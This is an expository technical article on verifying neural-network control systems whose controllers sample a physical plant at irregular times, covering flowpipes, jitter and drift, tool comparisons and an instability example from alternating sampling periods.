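# Verifying control systems whose controllers are not synchronised with the plant

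## The control loop, its clock and its reachable states

In digital control, a computer steers a physical process, such as the temperature of a room or the flight of a quadcopter. The computer repeatedly reads sensors, computes a command and sends it to an actuator, such as a heater or a motor. Between commands, the process keeps changing under the last command it received. Verifying such a system means proving mathematically that it never enters a forbidden state as long as conditions stay within stated limits. Most such proofs assume that the computer reads and acts at exact multiples of one fixed period.

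Real hardware often breaks the assumption that the controller reads sensors and issues commands simultaneously and at strictly regular intervals. Gaukler and Ulbrich explain in *Worst-Case Analysis of Digital Control Loops with Uncertain Input/Output Timing* that such timing makes the control engineer's work simpler but the computer harder to build. On multicore processors and networks of smart sensors, exact timing becomes impractical. Designers commonly guarantee only a time window for each reading and each command instead. Verification must then show that the system stays safe wherever in those windows the readings and commands fall.

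### A thermostat as a control loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe it with a differential equation, x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state (one or more numbers, such as positions, speeds or temperatures), x′ is its rate of change and u is the command. *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) uses a thermostat as its running example. The state is the room temperature, which follows x′ = K(ρ − x) when the heater is on and x′ = −Kx when it is off. K depends on the room and ρ on the heater's power. The temperature would approach ρ if the heater stayed on and fall towards zero if it stayed off, so zero stands for the temperature outside. The thermostat has to keep the room between 17 °C and 23 °C.

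Both equations have the form x′ = −Kx + u, with u = Kρ for "on" and u = 0 for "off", so the controller only has to choose u. At each sampling time tₖ it receives a measurement y(tₖ) and computes uₖ = h(y(tₖ)). The function h can be a simple thermostat rule that switches the heater off at 22 °C or above, switches it on at 18 °C or below, and otherwise changes nothing. It can also be a neural network, made of layers of neurons that each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant and apply a nonlinear function, often max(0, z), known as ReLU. Jiang trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons to imitate the thermostat rule, and its output was correct in 98.40% of 3,750 test cases and wrong in the other 60. A plant in a feedback loop with a trained network is called a neural network control system.

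Between samples the actuator keeps the last command, u(t) = uₖ for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁. This is called a zero-order hold, and it means that the controller cannot respond to a change in the plant until the next sample. With K = 0.5 per hour and ρ = 30 °C, the tightest limit on the time between samples comes from the case where the heater is off and the room is just above 18 °C at a sample, because the rule then leaves the heater off. After a time δ the temperature is 18·e^(−0.5δ), which reaches 17 °C after about 6.9 minutes. A room just below 22 °C with the heater on takes 16 minutes to reach 23 °C. A thermostat that samples every six minutes therefore keeps the room between 17 and 23 °C if it is in that range at one sample. For a plant this simple the samples need not be regular, as long as no gap exceeds 6.9 minutes. The range is an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that the system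 never leaves once it is inside.

In lockstep sampling, sensing, computing and acting all happen at exact multiples of one period T shared by the whole loop, so that tₖ = kT. In asynchronous sampling, the moments are not fixed in advance relative to the plant or to other controllers. Lockstep is still the norm in verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between tools for neural network control systems, with four tools and twelve benchmarks. The cruise-control benchmark has a control period of 0.1 s and the unicycle model of a car has one of 0.2 s, while the aircraft collision-avoidance system issues one advisory every second. One of the tools, immrax, drops the sampling and treats the network as if it delivered new commands continuously.

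### Modes, guards and jumps

The standard model for a system that switches between equations, as the heater does between its two, is the hybrid automaton. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) used one to describe the plant in an early method for verifying loops with neural controllers. A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equation. A guard is a condition on the continuous variables under which the system may jump from one mode to another. A mode invariant is a condition that must hold while the system stays in the mode. A jump can also carry a reset, which gives some variables new values at that instant. The thermostat needs no reset because the room temperature does not change instantly when the heater switches, but a timer that returns to zero at each sample does need one.

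In Jiang's automaton, the guard for switching off is x ≥ 22 and the invariant of the "on" mode is x ≤ 23. The guard for switching on is x ≤ 18 and the invariant of the "off" mode is x ≥ 17. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains that jump conditions determine when the system may switch, and violated invariants when it must. The heater may therefore switch off at any moment between 22 and 23 °C, and must do so at 23 °C. A room warming up from 20 °C has a range of possible futures, even though the differential equations contain no uncertainty. These include every run of the six-minute thermostat and many that a six-minute clock could not produce.

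Some formalisms instead use urgent jumps, which must happen as soon as the guard holds. The heater would then switch off at exactly 22 °C. Gaukler and Ulbrich prefer the permissive reading because a jump that may happen at any time in an interval naturally describes a sample whose exact time is unknown.

### Reachable sets and false alarms

A proof of safety has to cover every state that the system can enter from the given initial states under any allowed uncertainty. These states form the reachable set. In *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Maler (2014) writes the uncertainty as a disturbance v in x′ = f(x, v), where v can take any value in a known set V and no probabilities are attached to those values. The reachable set up to time t contains every state reached at any moment from 0 to t, from any starting point in the initial set X₀, under any disturbance signal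 with values in V. A simulation follows the system from one starting point under one disturbance signal, whereas reachability analysis covers all starting points and disturbance signals together, advancing one small time step at a time.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that no algorithm can decide for every neural network control system whether it ever enters a given set of states. In their proof, the plant only copies the command into the state, so the network's output becomes its next input. A ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers can carry out one step of a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose program can raise, lower and test two counters. The loop repeats this step forever, and whether such a machine halts is undecidable. Limiting the number of steps removes this obstacle, but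 exact analysis can still take a lot of computation, because by Jiang's worst-case count the exact output set of a ReLU network with N neurons can break up into on the order of 2ᴺ pieces.

Tools therefore compute an overapproximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may contain more. It usually takes the form of a flowpipe, a chain of sets that together enclose all trajectories over a time span. Jiang sets out a common construction for linear plants, x′ = Ax, which starts by multiplying X₀ by e^(δA) to get the states after exactly one step of length δ. The convex hull of the two sets (the smallest convex set around both) covers the straight lines between them. Real trajectories curve, however, so the construction enlarges the hull on all sides by

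α = (e^(δ‖A‖) − 1 − δ‖A‖) · ‖x‖,

which bounds the distance between the curve and the straight line, with ‖x‖ at its largest value in X₀. This gives the set for the first time slice, and further multiplications by e^(δA) give the later ones.

Suppose the thermostat's heater is off, the room starts between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, K is 0.5 per hour as before, and each step lasts six minutes. After one step the room is between 18.55 and 19.50 °C. The margin α is 0.026 °C, so the first slice runs from 18.52 to 20.53 °C. Multiplying the first slice by e^(−0.05) gives the second, which has a lower bound of 17.620 °C. The lowest temperature the room can actually reach by the end of the second step is 17.644 °C.

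If the flowpipe contains no forbidden states, neither does the true reachable set, because it lies inside the flowpipe. A safe verdict is therefore conclusive for the given model and time span. An overlap with the forbidden states is inconclusive. Suppose the room has to stay above 17.63 °C for these twelve minutes. It does, but the flowpipe dips to 17.620 °C, so the tool raises a false alarm. Halving the step length would be enough to remove it.

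Jiang's result for the thermostat with a neural controller is harder to judge. With the controller called every 0.1 time units, the flowpipe fell below the lower temperature limit between times 0.8 and 1.4, although the simulated runs stayed within bounds. Jiang explains that the slices become too large because the controller can only output "on" or "off", so the analysis carries the full set of temperatures forward under a given output. The thesis nevertheless says that the system enters the unsafe region, which the computation does not establish. One theorem also states the safety test as an "iff", although the test can prove only that a system is safe, not that it is unsafe. The introduction states this correctly.

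Gaukler and Ulbrich describe a gray area between simulation and overapproximation, where it is unknown whether any real trajectory goes. To measure it, they divide each variable's largest magnitude in the analysis by its largest magnitude in many random simulations, and report the worst ratio. A perfect tool would score 1. Simulation also helps to confirm that an alarm is genuine. Sasaki and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, the tool CORA first looked for violations with random simulations. If it found one, it repeated that run with reachability analysis, because a simulation alone is not a proof.

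Excess size in a flowpipe also tends to grow. Everett (2021) points out in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that a neural controller's outputs influence its next inputs, so any looseness in the bounds on the outputs compounds over time. Jumps add a further difficulty, because each set that touches a guard can start its own flowpipe. If five consecutive sets do so at every jump, ten jumps produce nearly ten million flowpipes. The usual remedy is clustering, which replaces several sets with one larger set that contains them all. This keeps the number of flowpipes manageable but adds volume that no trajectory visits. A sampled controller causes a jump at every sample, so it matters a great deal whether the sample occurs at one known instant or somewhere within a window.

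### Three ways of falling out of step

"Not synchronised" can mean at least three things, and a method that copes with one of them may be no help with another.

Sampling or actuation times may vary, and Gaukler and Ulbrich allow for this by giving each sensor and each actuator its own window around the nominal time kT. The variation can also be deliberate. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the neural controller receives a new measurement only when a triggering rule is met, which reduces communication, and a zero-order hold covers the time between measurements. These intervals are whole numbers of ticks of an underlying discrete clock, so the scheme still relies on a common time base.

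The plant may change mode between samples even if the controller's clock is perfect. If somebody opens a window just after a sample and K doubles to 1 per hour, a room at 18 °C with the heater off will cool to 16.3 °C in the six minutes before the next measurement. The sampling period is then no longer safe. Many formal definitions cannot represent such a change. Schilling and Zimmermann, for example, treat the plant as a function that acts once per control step and ignore the states in between.

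Controllers in the same system may run on different clocks. Two controllers with exact periods of 10 ms and 15 ms repeat their joint schedule every 30 ms, which is called their hyperperiod. An analysis can work through the schedule within one hyperperiod. If one clock runs slightly fast, the schedule shifts a little each time, and eventually the two controllers act in an order that the original schedule never included.

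### Jitter and drift

How much a timing error matters depends on what the next event takes as its reference. Forets, Freire and Schilling (2020), in *Efficient reachability analysis of parametric linear hybrid systems with time-triggered transitions*, consider a digital controller that follows a wall clock and sends a signal at multiples of its sampling time. One signal may arrive late by ε, but the following ones do not shift, because the wall clock is still the reference. This is jitter, a bounded deviation of each event from its nominal time:

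tₖ = kT + εₖ, with |εₖ| ≤ ε.

Drift arises when the controller measures each interval from the previous event, or by a separate clock. The errors then add up:

tₖ₊₁ = tₖ + T + εₖ, so that |tₖ − kT| can grow to kε (with t₀ = 0).

If a controller samples every 10 ms with an error of at most 0.1 ms, its 1,000th sample is due after 10 seconds. Under jitter, the sample arrives within 0.1 ms of that time. Under drift, it can be up to 100 ms early or late, which is ten periods, so the controller may have taken anywhere from 990 to 1,010 samples by then. Independent random errors would partly cancel, typically leaving a discrepancy of a few milliseconds, but a proof must still cover the full 100 ms because a clock that runs 1% slow reaches it.

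The gaps between neighbouring samples vary more under jitter than under drift. Under jitter, one sample can be 0.1 ms early and the next 0.1 ms late, so a gap can be anywhere from 9.8 to 10.2 ms, while under drift it stays between 9.9 and 10.1 ms. For a single controller and a plant whose equation does not depend on absolute time, only the gaps influence the motion, so drift need not be more dangerous than jitter. Drift causes problems when the absolute sample times also matter, for example because there is a second controller, a disturbance follows a timetable, or the analysis assumes that those times are known.

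## Verification with a fixed sampling period

Lockstep sampling, with no jitter or drift, is the simplest timing to verify. Most tools for neural network control systems assume this timing and assume that the controller computes its command instantly, so they can analyse the system one period at a time.

### The loop, one period at a time

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe the procedure that CORA follows. It starts from a set R₀ that contains all the initial states, and repeats these steps for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

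1. Take the set Rₖ, which contains every state the plant can be in at time kT.
2. Compute a set Yₖ that contains every output the network can give for those states.
3. Combine states and commands, and treat the command as an extra state that does not change: x′ = f(x, u, v), u′ = 0. This is the zero-order hold.
4. Compute the flowpipe from kT to (k+1)T and check it against the forbidden states.
5. Keep the set of states at the instant (k+1)T, discard the old commands, and call the result Rₖ₊₁.

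The command is constant in step 4, so an ordinary flowpipe method can handle the whole period without information about the network. If each step returns a set that contains the true one, the final set also contains the true one. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of the same name that uses this loop. The tool also allows calculations before and after the network, such as turning two positions into a distance or limiting the command to what the actuator can deliver.

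Suppose the plant x′ = u has a sampling period of 0.5 s and initial states between −1 and 1. The network computes u = −x with two ReLU neurons, as max(0, −x) − max(0, x). Over the first period, each initial state x changes by 0.5u = −0.5x, so the true range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5.

A tool that records only ranges stores the fact that x and u both lie between −1 and 1, but not which command belongs to which state. It must therefore allow for x = 1 together with u = 1, and it computes a range from −1.5 to 1.5. The range grows by half in every period. After ten periods it extends to 57.7 on either side of zero, while the real state is within 0.001 of zero.

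### What a known sampling time saves

The tool needs the network's outputs only once per period, because nothing that happens between samples affects the command. It also evaluates the network on the states at a single instant, which usually form a smaller set than the states over an interval. In the thermostat example, the range of temperatures after exactly six minutes was 0.95 degrees wide, while the flowpipe slice for those six minutes was more than twice as wide. If the sample could fall anywhere in the six minutes, the tool would have to evaluate the network on the wider set.

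A sample at a known instant also produces only one set to continue from, so the flowpipes do not multiply as they can when several slices touch a guard. Ten samples produce ten consecutive flowpipe segments. The link between state and command is also easier to preserve, because the command at time kT depends only on the current state, whereas with an uncertain sampling time it depends on the state at some unknown earlier moment.

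The updates do not have to be equally spaced. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) allows any increasing sequence of update times t₀, t₁, t₂, …. The loop stays the same, except that the flowpipes differ in length. But the algorithm requires the times in advance. It follows a box of states for part of an interval and estimates how wide the box will be at the next update. If the estimate is too large, it goes back to the start of the interval and splits the box. The smaller boxes can reuse the network bounds already computed for the large one, so splitting adds little computation.

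A fixed period also makes it possible to leave out the time between samples. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) combine the network and one control period of the plant into a single map, xₖ₊₁ = Φ(xₖ). They replace the differential equation with a standard numerical integration formula, and their proofs apply to the resulting map. To cover the real plant, they would have to add a bound on the integration error at the sampling instants and a further bound for the time between samples. They argue that existing integrators supply both.

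Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, likewise compute ranges at chosen time points. Their tool, DeepNNC, treats the whole loop as a black box and simulates it from selected initial states. It then uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the result can change when the initial state changes. If two initial values a < b lead to results φ(a) and φ(b), no initial value between them can lead to a result below

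(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

DeepNNC divides the intervals further until this bound is close enough to the lowest simulated value. The bound holds only if L is large enough, and the tool has to estimate L. The tool could also miss a violation between two chosen time points.

### How the tools keep commands and states together

CORA stores sets as polynomial zonotopes, which are formulas containing parameters that each range from −1 to 1. The same parameter can appear in the formulas for both the state and the command. In the example above, the initial state is x = α.

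To pass this formula through the network, Kochdumper and colleagues replace each neuron by a quadratic function plus an error interval. For a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1, their closed-form choice is 0.25z² + 0.5z + 0.25, which exceeds max(0, z) by at most 0.25. When the tool subtracts one neuron's output from the other's, the squared terms cancel, leaving u = −α ± 0.25. The state at the end of the period is therefore 0.5α ± 0.125, which lies between −0.625 and 0.625. This range is wider than the true range of ±0.5 but narrower than the starting range, whereas the range without the link grew to ±1.5. Using straight lines instead of quadratics would give ±0.75.

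POLAR-Express uses Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. The polynomials express the current state in terms of the initial state, so they can preserve this dependency over many periods. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from methods that only enclose the range of states, among which they include CORA, JuliaReach and NNV. However, polynomial zonotopes do preserve dependencies, as the example shows, although their parameters are not the initial state variables. Wang and colleagues expect Taylor models to work better for large initial sets and long time spans, but to require heavy computation with polynomials in many variables.

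JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes, a simpler kind of set with flat sides, for the network. Kochdumper and colleagues say that JuliaReach loses dependencies when converting between the two. NNV uses star sets, which are described by linear constraints, and relies on CORA for nonlinear plants.

Verisig turns the network itself into a hybrid automaton. Ivanov and colleagues consider networks whose neurons apply the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They define g(s) = σ(sz), which satisfies

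g′ = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(z).

Solving this differential equation from s = 0 to s = 1 therefore gives the neuron's output. The variable s is an artificial time, separate from the plant's clock. Each hidden layer becomes a mode of the automaton, and an ordinary flowpipe tool can process the network and plant together. The automaton needs two variables for each neuron in a layer, which makes the method slow for wide networks.

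Ivanov and colleagues tried Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car must gather speed on one hill to climb another. The car moves in discrete steps and receives one command per step, so the timing is again fixed. They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and proved for 12 of them that the car reaches the top with a score of at least 90. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. In the remaining interval, they found a starting position from which the car scored only 88.

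It is hard to say which approach is best, because each tool's developers report that their own tool performs best. Kochdumper and colleagues found their polynomial zonotope method faster than the other tools on all but two of their benchmarks, but they took the other tools' times from earlier publications. Wang and colleagues report that POLAR-Express was the most efficient and gave the tightest sets in a comparison with six other tools, including CORA.

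Xie and Alanwar point out that many of these tools use Taylor polynomials, which are accurate near one point, whereas reachability analysis requires accuracy across a whole set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, an enclosure based on a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 was 30 million times as wide as the true range. One based on Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over an entire interval, was 1.3 times as wide. The advantage of Chebyshev polynomials disappears when the plant and controller contain only polynomials, and it matters most for functions that switch sharply between control modes.

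### Results from the 2025 competition

The ARCH competition compares tools on equal hardware, although neither POLAR-Express nor Verisig took part in 2025. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools' attempts at twelve benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several versions, with different controllers or starting conditions, which makes 23 problems in all. Every problem has one fixed sampling period. Only CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, has a stated "latency", of 0.02 s, and the report's discussion of it refers to frequent control steps, not to a varying delay. The 2026 competition kept the same periods for cruise control, the unicycle and aircraft collision avoidance.

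| Benchmark | Period | Periods to analyse | Tools that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.1 s | 50 | 5 |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight), ReLU network | 1 s | 20 | 4 |
| TORA, sigmoid and tanh networks | 0.5 s | 10 | 5 |
| Unicycle | 0.2 s | 50 | 3 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (8 versions) | 1 s | 10 | 4, one of them only in 4 versions |
| Single pendulum | 0.05 s | 20 | 5, with conflicting verdicts |
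| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 0.05 s | 20 | 2 |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 0.02 s | 20 | 3 |
| Airplane | 0.1 s | 20 | 4 |
| Attitude control | 0.1 s | 30 | 4, with conflicting verdicts |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 s | 50 | 2 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1 s | 40 | 0 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 0.2 s | 30 | 2 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 0.2 s | 30 | 5 |
| CartPole | 0.02 s | 500 | 1, for a smaller initial set |

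A tool decided a problem if it proved that the system meets its specification or found a case where it does not. CORA and CROWN-Reach each decided 21 of the 23 problems, JuliaReach and NNV 15 each, and immrax six. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. CORA's total includes CartPole, which it decided only after reducing the range of each initial variable to 40% of its original length.

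CartPole requires ten times as many passes through the loop as any other benchmark. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect that most tools fail on it for this reason, since each exchange between network and plant can add excess states to the computed reachable set. A shorter period can therefore make a system harder to verify, even though it lets the controller respond sooner. No tool could handle the safety condition for spacecraft docking, although the plant is simple and there are only 40 periods. The condition is a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target, and it is nonlinear in the position and velocity coordinates.

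No tool did best throughout. CORA verified the quadrotor in 30 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the initial set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach verified it only when each initial range was cut to a hundredth of its original length. On the double pendulum with the less robust controller, CORA reached no verdict, while CROWN-Reach took 67 seconds and JuliaReach took 40 minutes.

A controller's training can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. The navigation benchmark has two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states to make it less sensitive to small disturbances. CORA verified the first in 423 seconds and the second in 2 seconds.

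The single pendulum shows that the timing model can change the verdict. Four tools hold each command for 0.05 s and prove that the pendulum swings into the required range within half a second and stays there until the one-second mark. immrax uses the same plant and network but assumes continuous feedback, and a simulation from one corner of the initial set then fails to reach the range in time. A proof for one timing model therefore does not guarantee the same result for the other. The report also lists attitude control as a case where immrax disagrees with the other tools, but it is inconsistent about immrax's result. Its results table records a violation, while its text says that immrax verified the benchmark.

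### When computing the command takes time

A real controller cannot measure the plant and respond at the same instant. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, allow for computing time while keeping the fixed period. In their model, the controller reads the state at jT and may take any time shorter than T to compute the command, which always takes effect at (j+1)T and remains until (j+2)T. Variations in computing time therefore do not affect the plant, and the analysis only has to include a constant delay of one period.

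The drawback is that commands rely on older measurements. The six-minute thermostat kept the room above 17 °C when its commands took effect immediately. With Clavière and colleagues' timing, a room just above 18 °C with the heater off would get no heat for 12 minutes and would cool to 16.3 °C. The thermostat would have to sample at least every 3.4 minutes to stay within its limits.

Clavière and colleagues apply their model to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it commands the drone to keep its heading or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. In their scenario the drone flies at 700 feet per second and the other aircraft at 600, so in a head-on approach the gap closes by 1,300 feet every second. A command takes effect one second after the measurement and stays in force for another second. By then the two aircraft can be 2,600 feet closer than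 they were at the measurement. A separation under 500 feet counts as a collision in the model.

Since there are only five commands, the analysis can store each box of states with a single command. For each pair, it follows the box for one period under that command, then pairs the resulting box with each command the network could choose for the states at the start of the period. This preserves the link between commands and states without polynomials. The pairing also helps in ACAS Xu, where the previous command determines which of five networks runs next.

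However, the number of pairs can grow quickly. If every box allowed all five commands, the 20 one-second steps of the scenario would produce 5²⁰ pairs, or about 95 trillion. The actual number depends on how often a box extends across the boundary between two commands.

### What an algorithm can decide

Verification is undecidable even when the controller and plant run in strict lockstep. Schilling and Zimmermann proved under this assumption that no algorithm can settle every case, and the difficulty in their proof comes from running the network repeatedly.

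Limiting the network's depth does not help either. Schilling and Zimmermann show that one hidden layer is enough if it can be wide. They place the six hidden layers of their original network side by side in a single layer and feed each original layer's result into the next one on the following pass. Seven passes through the loop are then equivalent to one pass through the original network. A counter marks every seventh pass so that intermediate results cannot count as reaching the target.

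For some plants, the problem is at least semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm will eventually find a violation if one exists but may run forever if the system is safe. The algorithm can run the system and check each new state if there is a single starting point, but for a set of starting points it has to compute sets of states. A ReLU network turns a set bounded by flat faces into a finite number of such sets. If the plant does the same, the algorithm can compute and check the exact reachable set after each step.

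Schilling and Zimmermann extend this to every plant that finite automata can describe when reading numbers as infinite strings of digits. Such plants include multi-mode linear maps, which apply one of several linear formulas at each step and can describe adaptive cruise control. A search is guaranteed to find any violation, but it may never confirm safety. The result covers only the states at the steps, not between them.

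Ivanov and colleagues prove that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. They consider whether, given a range for each input, the output of a single pass through the network can fall in a certain set, so their result does not contradict the one above. Their proof replaces each input y by a new variable of the form e^(−y/d), where d is a common denominator of the network's weights. The exponentials in the sigmoid functions then become whole-number powers of the new variables. This leaves a question about polynomials, which existing algorithms can decide. With more hidden layers, some exponentials remain, and decidability then follows only if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

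The theorem for one layer also requires e^b to be rational for every constant b that a hidden neuron adds to its inputs, with a similar condition on the limits of the input ranges. Taken literally, this excludes almost every network on a computer, because computers store b as a rational number and e raised to a nonzero rational number is always irrational. Ivanov and colleagues consider the condition mild because an arbitrarily small change to the network's parameters can satisfy it. The guarantee then applies to the altered network, which differs slightly from the one in the controller.

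## What goes wrong when sampling times vary

The methods in the previous section require the time of each sample to be known. In practice, the intervals between samples vary. This variation can make a control loop unstable, and it makes the reachable set harder to compute even when the loop stays stable.

### Where the variation comes from

A controller usually shares its processor with other programs. Schwarzmann and Käser (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling-Time Jitter*, describe the central computers of modern cars, where an operating-system timer starts each function but competing tasks can delay it. A common rule of thumb accepts timing errors of up to 10% of the sampling period. They support it with a calculation for the PID controller, the most widely used type, which responds to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. If every interval is 10% too long, the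 strength of the responses to the sum and the rate of change changes by about 10%. The calculation assumes that all intervals are too long by the same amount, so it does not cover intervals that vary between samples.

Networks add delays between sensor and controller and between controller and actuator. Zhang, Branicky and Phillips warn in *Stability of Networked Control Systems* that these delays can destabilise a loop and that some messages are lost. If a command is lost, the actuator holds the previous one for a second period, so the interval between updates doubles. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) gives a typical communication delay of 10 to 15 ms for a robot whose neural network runs on a separate server.

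A neural network's inference time, the time it takes to compute an output, also varies. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed seven networks for self-driving cars, giving them the same input throughout. The lane detector LaneNet took 82 ms on average, but its slowest run took 282 ms longer than its fastest. The object detector YOLOv3 took 173 ms on average, with a difference of 57 ms between its slowest and fastest runs. Other programs competing for memory and processors contribute to the variation. When the images change, their content also affects inference time. For example, the detector Faster R-CNN first proposes possible objects and then examines them, so its time depends on how many the scene contains.

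A designer can restore a fixed period by always waiting for the slowest case. LaneNet would need a deadline of about 340 ms, although more than 95% of its runs finish within 160 ms. Liu and colleagues object that this wastes about 180 ms of processor time in most runs. In a control loop, the controller would also act on older measurements. These are large perception networks, and the times include image processing, so running times probably vary much less for the small controllers in verification benchmarks.

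Inference can also take far longer than a control period. Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured four of them. A single inference took 117 to 396 ms on a powerful desktop graphics card and 304 to 2,603 ms on a small computer of the kind robots carry. The control period for delicate handling tasks is about 33 ms.

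Many robots therefore compute their next few movements while still carrying out the previous ones. *FASTER* (2026) points out that an inference almost never ends exactly on a tick of the robot's control clock, so the next inference has to wait for the following tick. With a tick every 33 ms, the next inference can start after 99 ms if the current one takes 98 ms, but only after 132 ms if it takes 100 ms, so an extra 2 ms of computing time lengthens the sampling interval by 33 ms.

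*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such delays using simulated robots and objects moving at 0.1 m/s. A delay of 100 ms, during which the object moves one centimetre, reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Part of the loss came from robots pausing while they waited for the network. The experiments used fixed delays, so they did not measure the effect of varying delays. Wen and colleagues also tested a remedy, which is to start each inference as soon as the last one ends. With a 100 ms delay and 50 ms per movement, this reduces the average age of the observation behind each movement from 200 ms to 125 ms. However, it also makes the sampling interval equal to the inference time, so the interval varies whenever the inference time does.

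Clock errors are much smaller but cause drift. If a controller's clock runs 50 parts per million fast, each 10 ms interval is wrong by only half a microsecond, but the schedule shifts by 10 ms every 200 seconds.

An attacker with access to the network could also deliberately delay messages in a pattern that would rarely arise by accident. An estimate based on random delays does not cover such an attack, but a proof for every sequence of sampling intervals within stated limits does, provided the attacker cannot exceed those limits.

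### Two stable periods, one unstable loop

For a linear plant, the effect of varying intervals can be calculated exactly. Let the plant be x′ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are matrices, and let the controller command uₖ = Kxₖ when it measures the state xₖ at time tₖ. The command stays constant until the next sample, so after a time θ the state is

x(tₖ + θ) = exp(Aθ)xₖ + (∫₀^θ exp(As) ds)Buₖ.

Here exp is the matrix exponential, which plays the role that e^(−Kt) played for the thermostat. The first term describes what the plant would do without a command, and the second adds the accumulated effect of the held command. Setting θ to the full interval h and replacing uₖ with Kxₖ gives the sampled map:

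xₖ₊₁ = M(h)xₖ, with M(h) = exp(Ah) + (∫₀^h exp(As) ds)BK.

*Recent developments on the stability of systems with aperiodic sampling* (Hetel, Fiter and colleagues, 2017) derives this map and explains that a loop with constant period T is stable, meaning its state tends to zero from every starting point, exactly when all eigenvalues of M(T) have magnitude below 1. The largest of these magnitudes is the spectral radius.

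Their first example comes from Wei Zhang's 2001 doctoral thesis. Writing each matrix row by row, it has A = [[1, 3], [2, 1]], B = (1, 0.6) and K = −(1, 6). For periods of 0.18 and 0.54 seconds, the maps are

M(0.18) ≈ [[1.078, −0.757], [0.286, 0.358]],

M(0.54) ≈ [[2.031, −4.843], [1.366, −3.011]].

Their spectral radii are 0.776 and 0.708, so the loop is stable at either period. If the intervals alternate, the map over two samples is

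M(0.54)M(0.18) ≈ [[0.807, −3.272], [0.613, −2.113]],

which has eigenvalues of about −1.005 and −0.301. The first has a magnitude above 1, so the loop is unstable.

The state grows by only 0.5% every two samples, so it takes about 100 seconds to double. A short simulation would show an oscillation of nearly constant size, which is easy to mistake for slow settling.

This can happen because the spectral radius describes the effect of applying a matrix repeatedly, and a stable matrix can still enlarge the state at first. M(0.54) takes the state (0, 1) to (−4.84, −3.01), nearly six times as far from zero. If the intervals stay at 0.54 seconds, the state eventually returns towards zero. But an interval of a different length can rotate the state into a direction that the next long interval stretches again.

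The average interval in the alternating sequence is 0.36 seconds. The spectral radius at a constant period of 0.36 seconds is 0.62, lower than at either 0.18 or 0.54, so checking the average would be even more misleading than checking the two periods. The sequence also fits the definition of jitter, because a clock with a period of 0.36 seconds produces it if the samples come alternately 0.09 seconds late and 0.09 seconds early.

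Variation of 15% in the sampling interval can destabilise a control loop. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (Schwarzmann and Lunze, 2026) simulates a lightly damped plant with a nominal period of 0.1 seconds. A controller designed only for that period kept the loop stable when every interval was 15% too long or every interval was 15% too short, but the loop diverged when long and short intervals alternated. Two other controllers, designed to account for jitter, kept the loop stable under the same alternating sequence.

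Schwarzmann and Käser describe a timing error as a change in the plant. If an interval is longer by a factor of 1 + ε, the next sample is the same as if the interval had been correct and both A and B had been multiplied by 1 + ε. Varying intervals therefore affect the controller in the same way as a plant that speeds up and slows down from sample to sample.

Sampling fast enough keeps many linear loops stable even when the intervals vary. Hetel and colleagues cite a 1987 theorem by Hsu and Sastry that if a linear loop is exponentially stable with continuous feedback, it is also stable for every sequence of sampling intervals below some positive limit. Zhang's example meets this condition. Finding a useful value for the limit requires dedicated stability tests.

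### How a sampling window enlarges the reachable set

Lockstep methods, such as the one in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), evaluate the network only on the states at one instant. If the sample can come up to ζ early or late, a tool has to evaluate it on every state the plant can be in between kT − ζ and kT + ζ.

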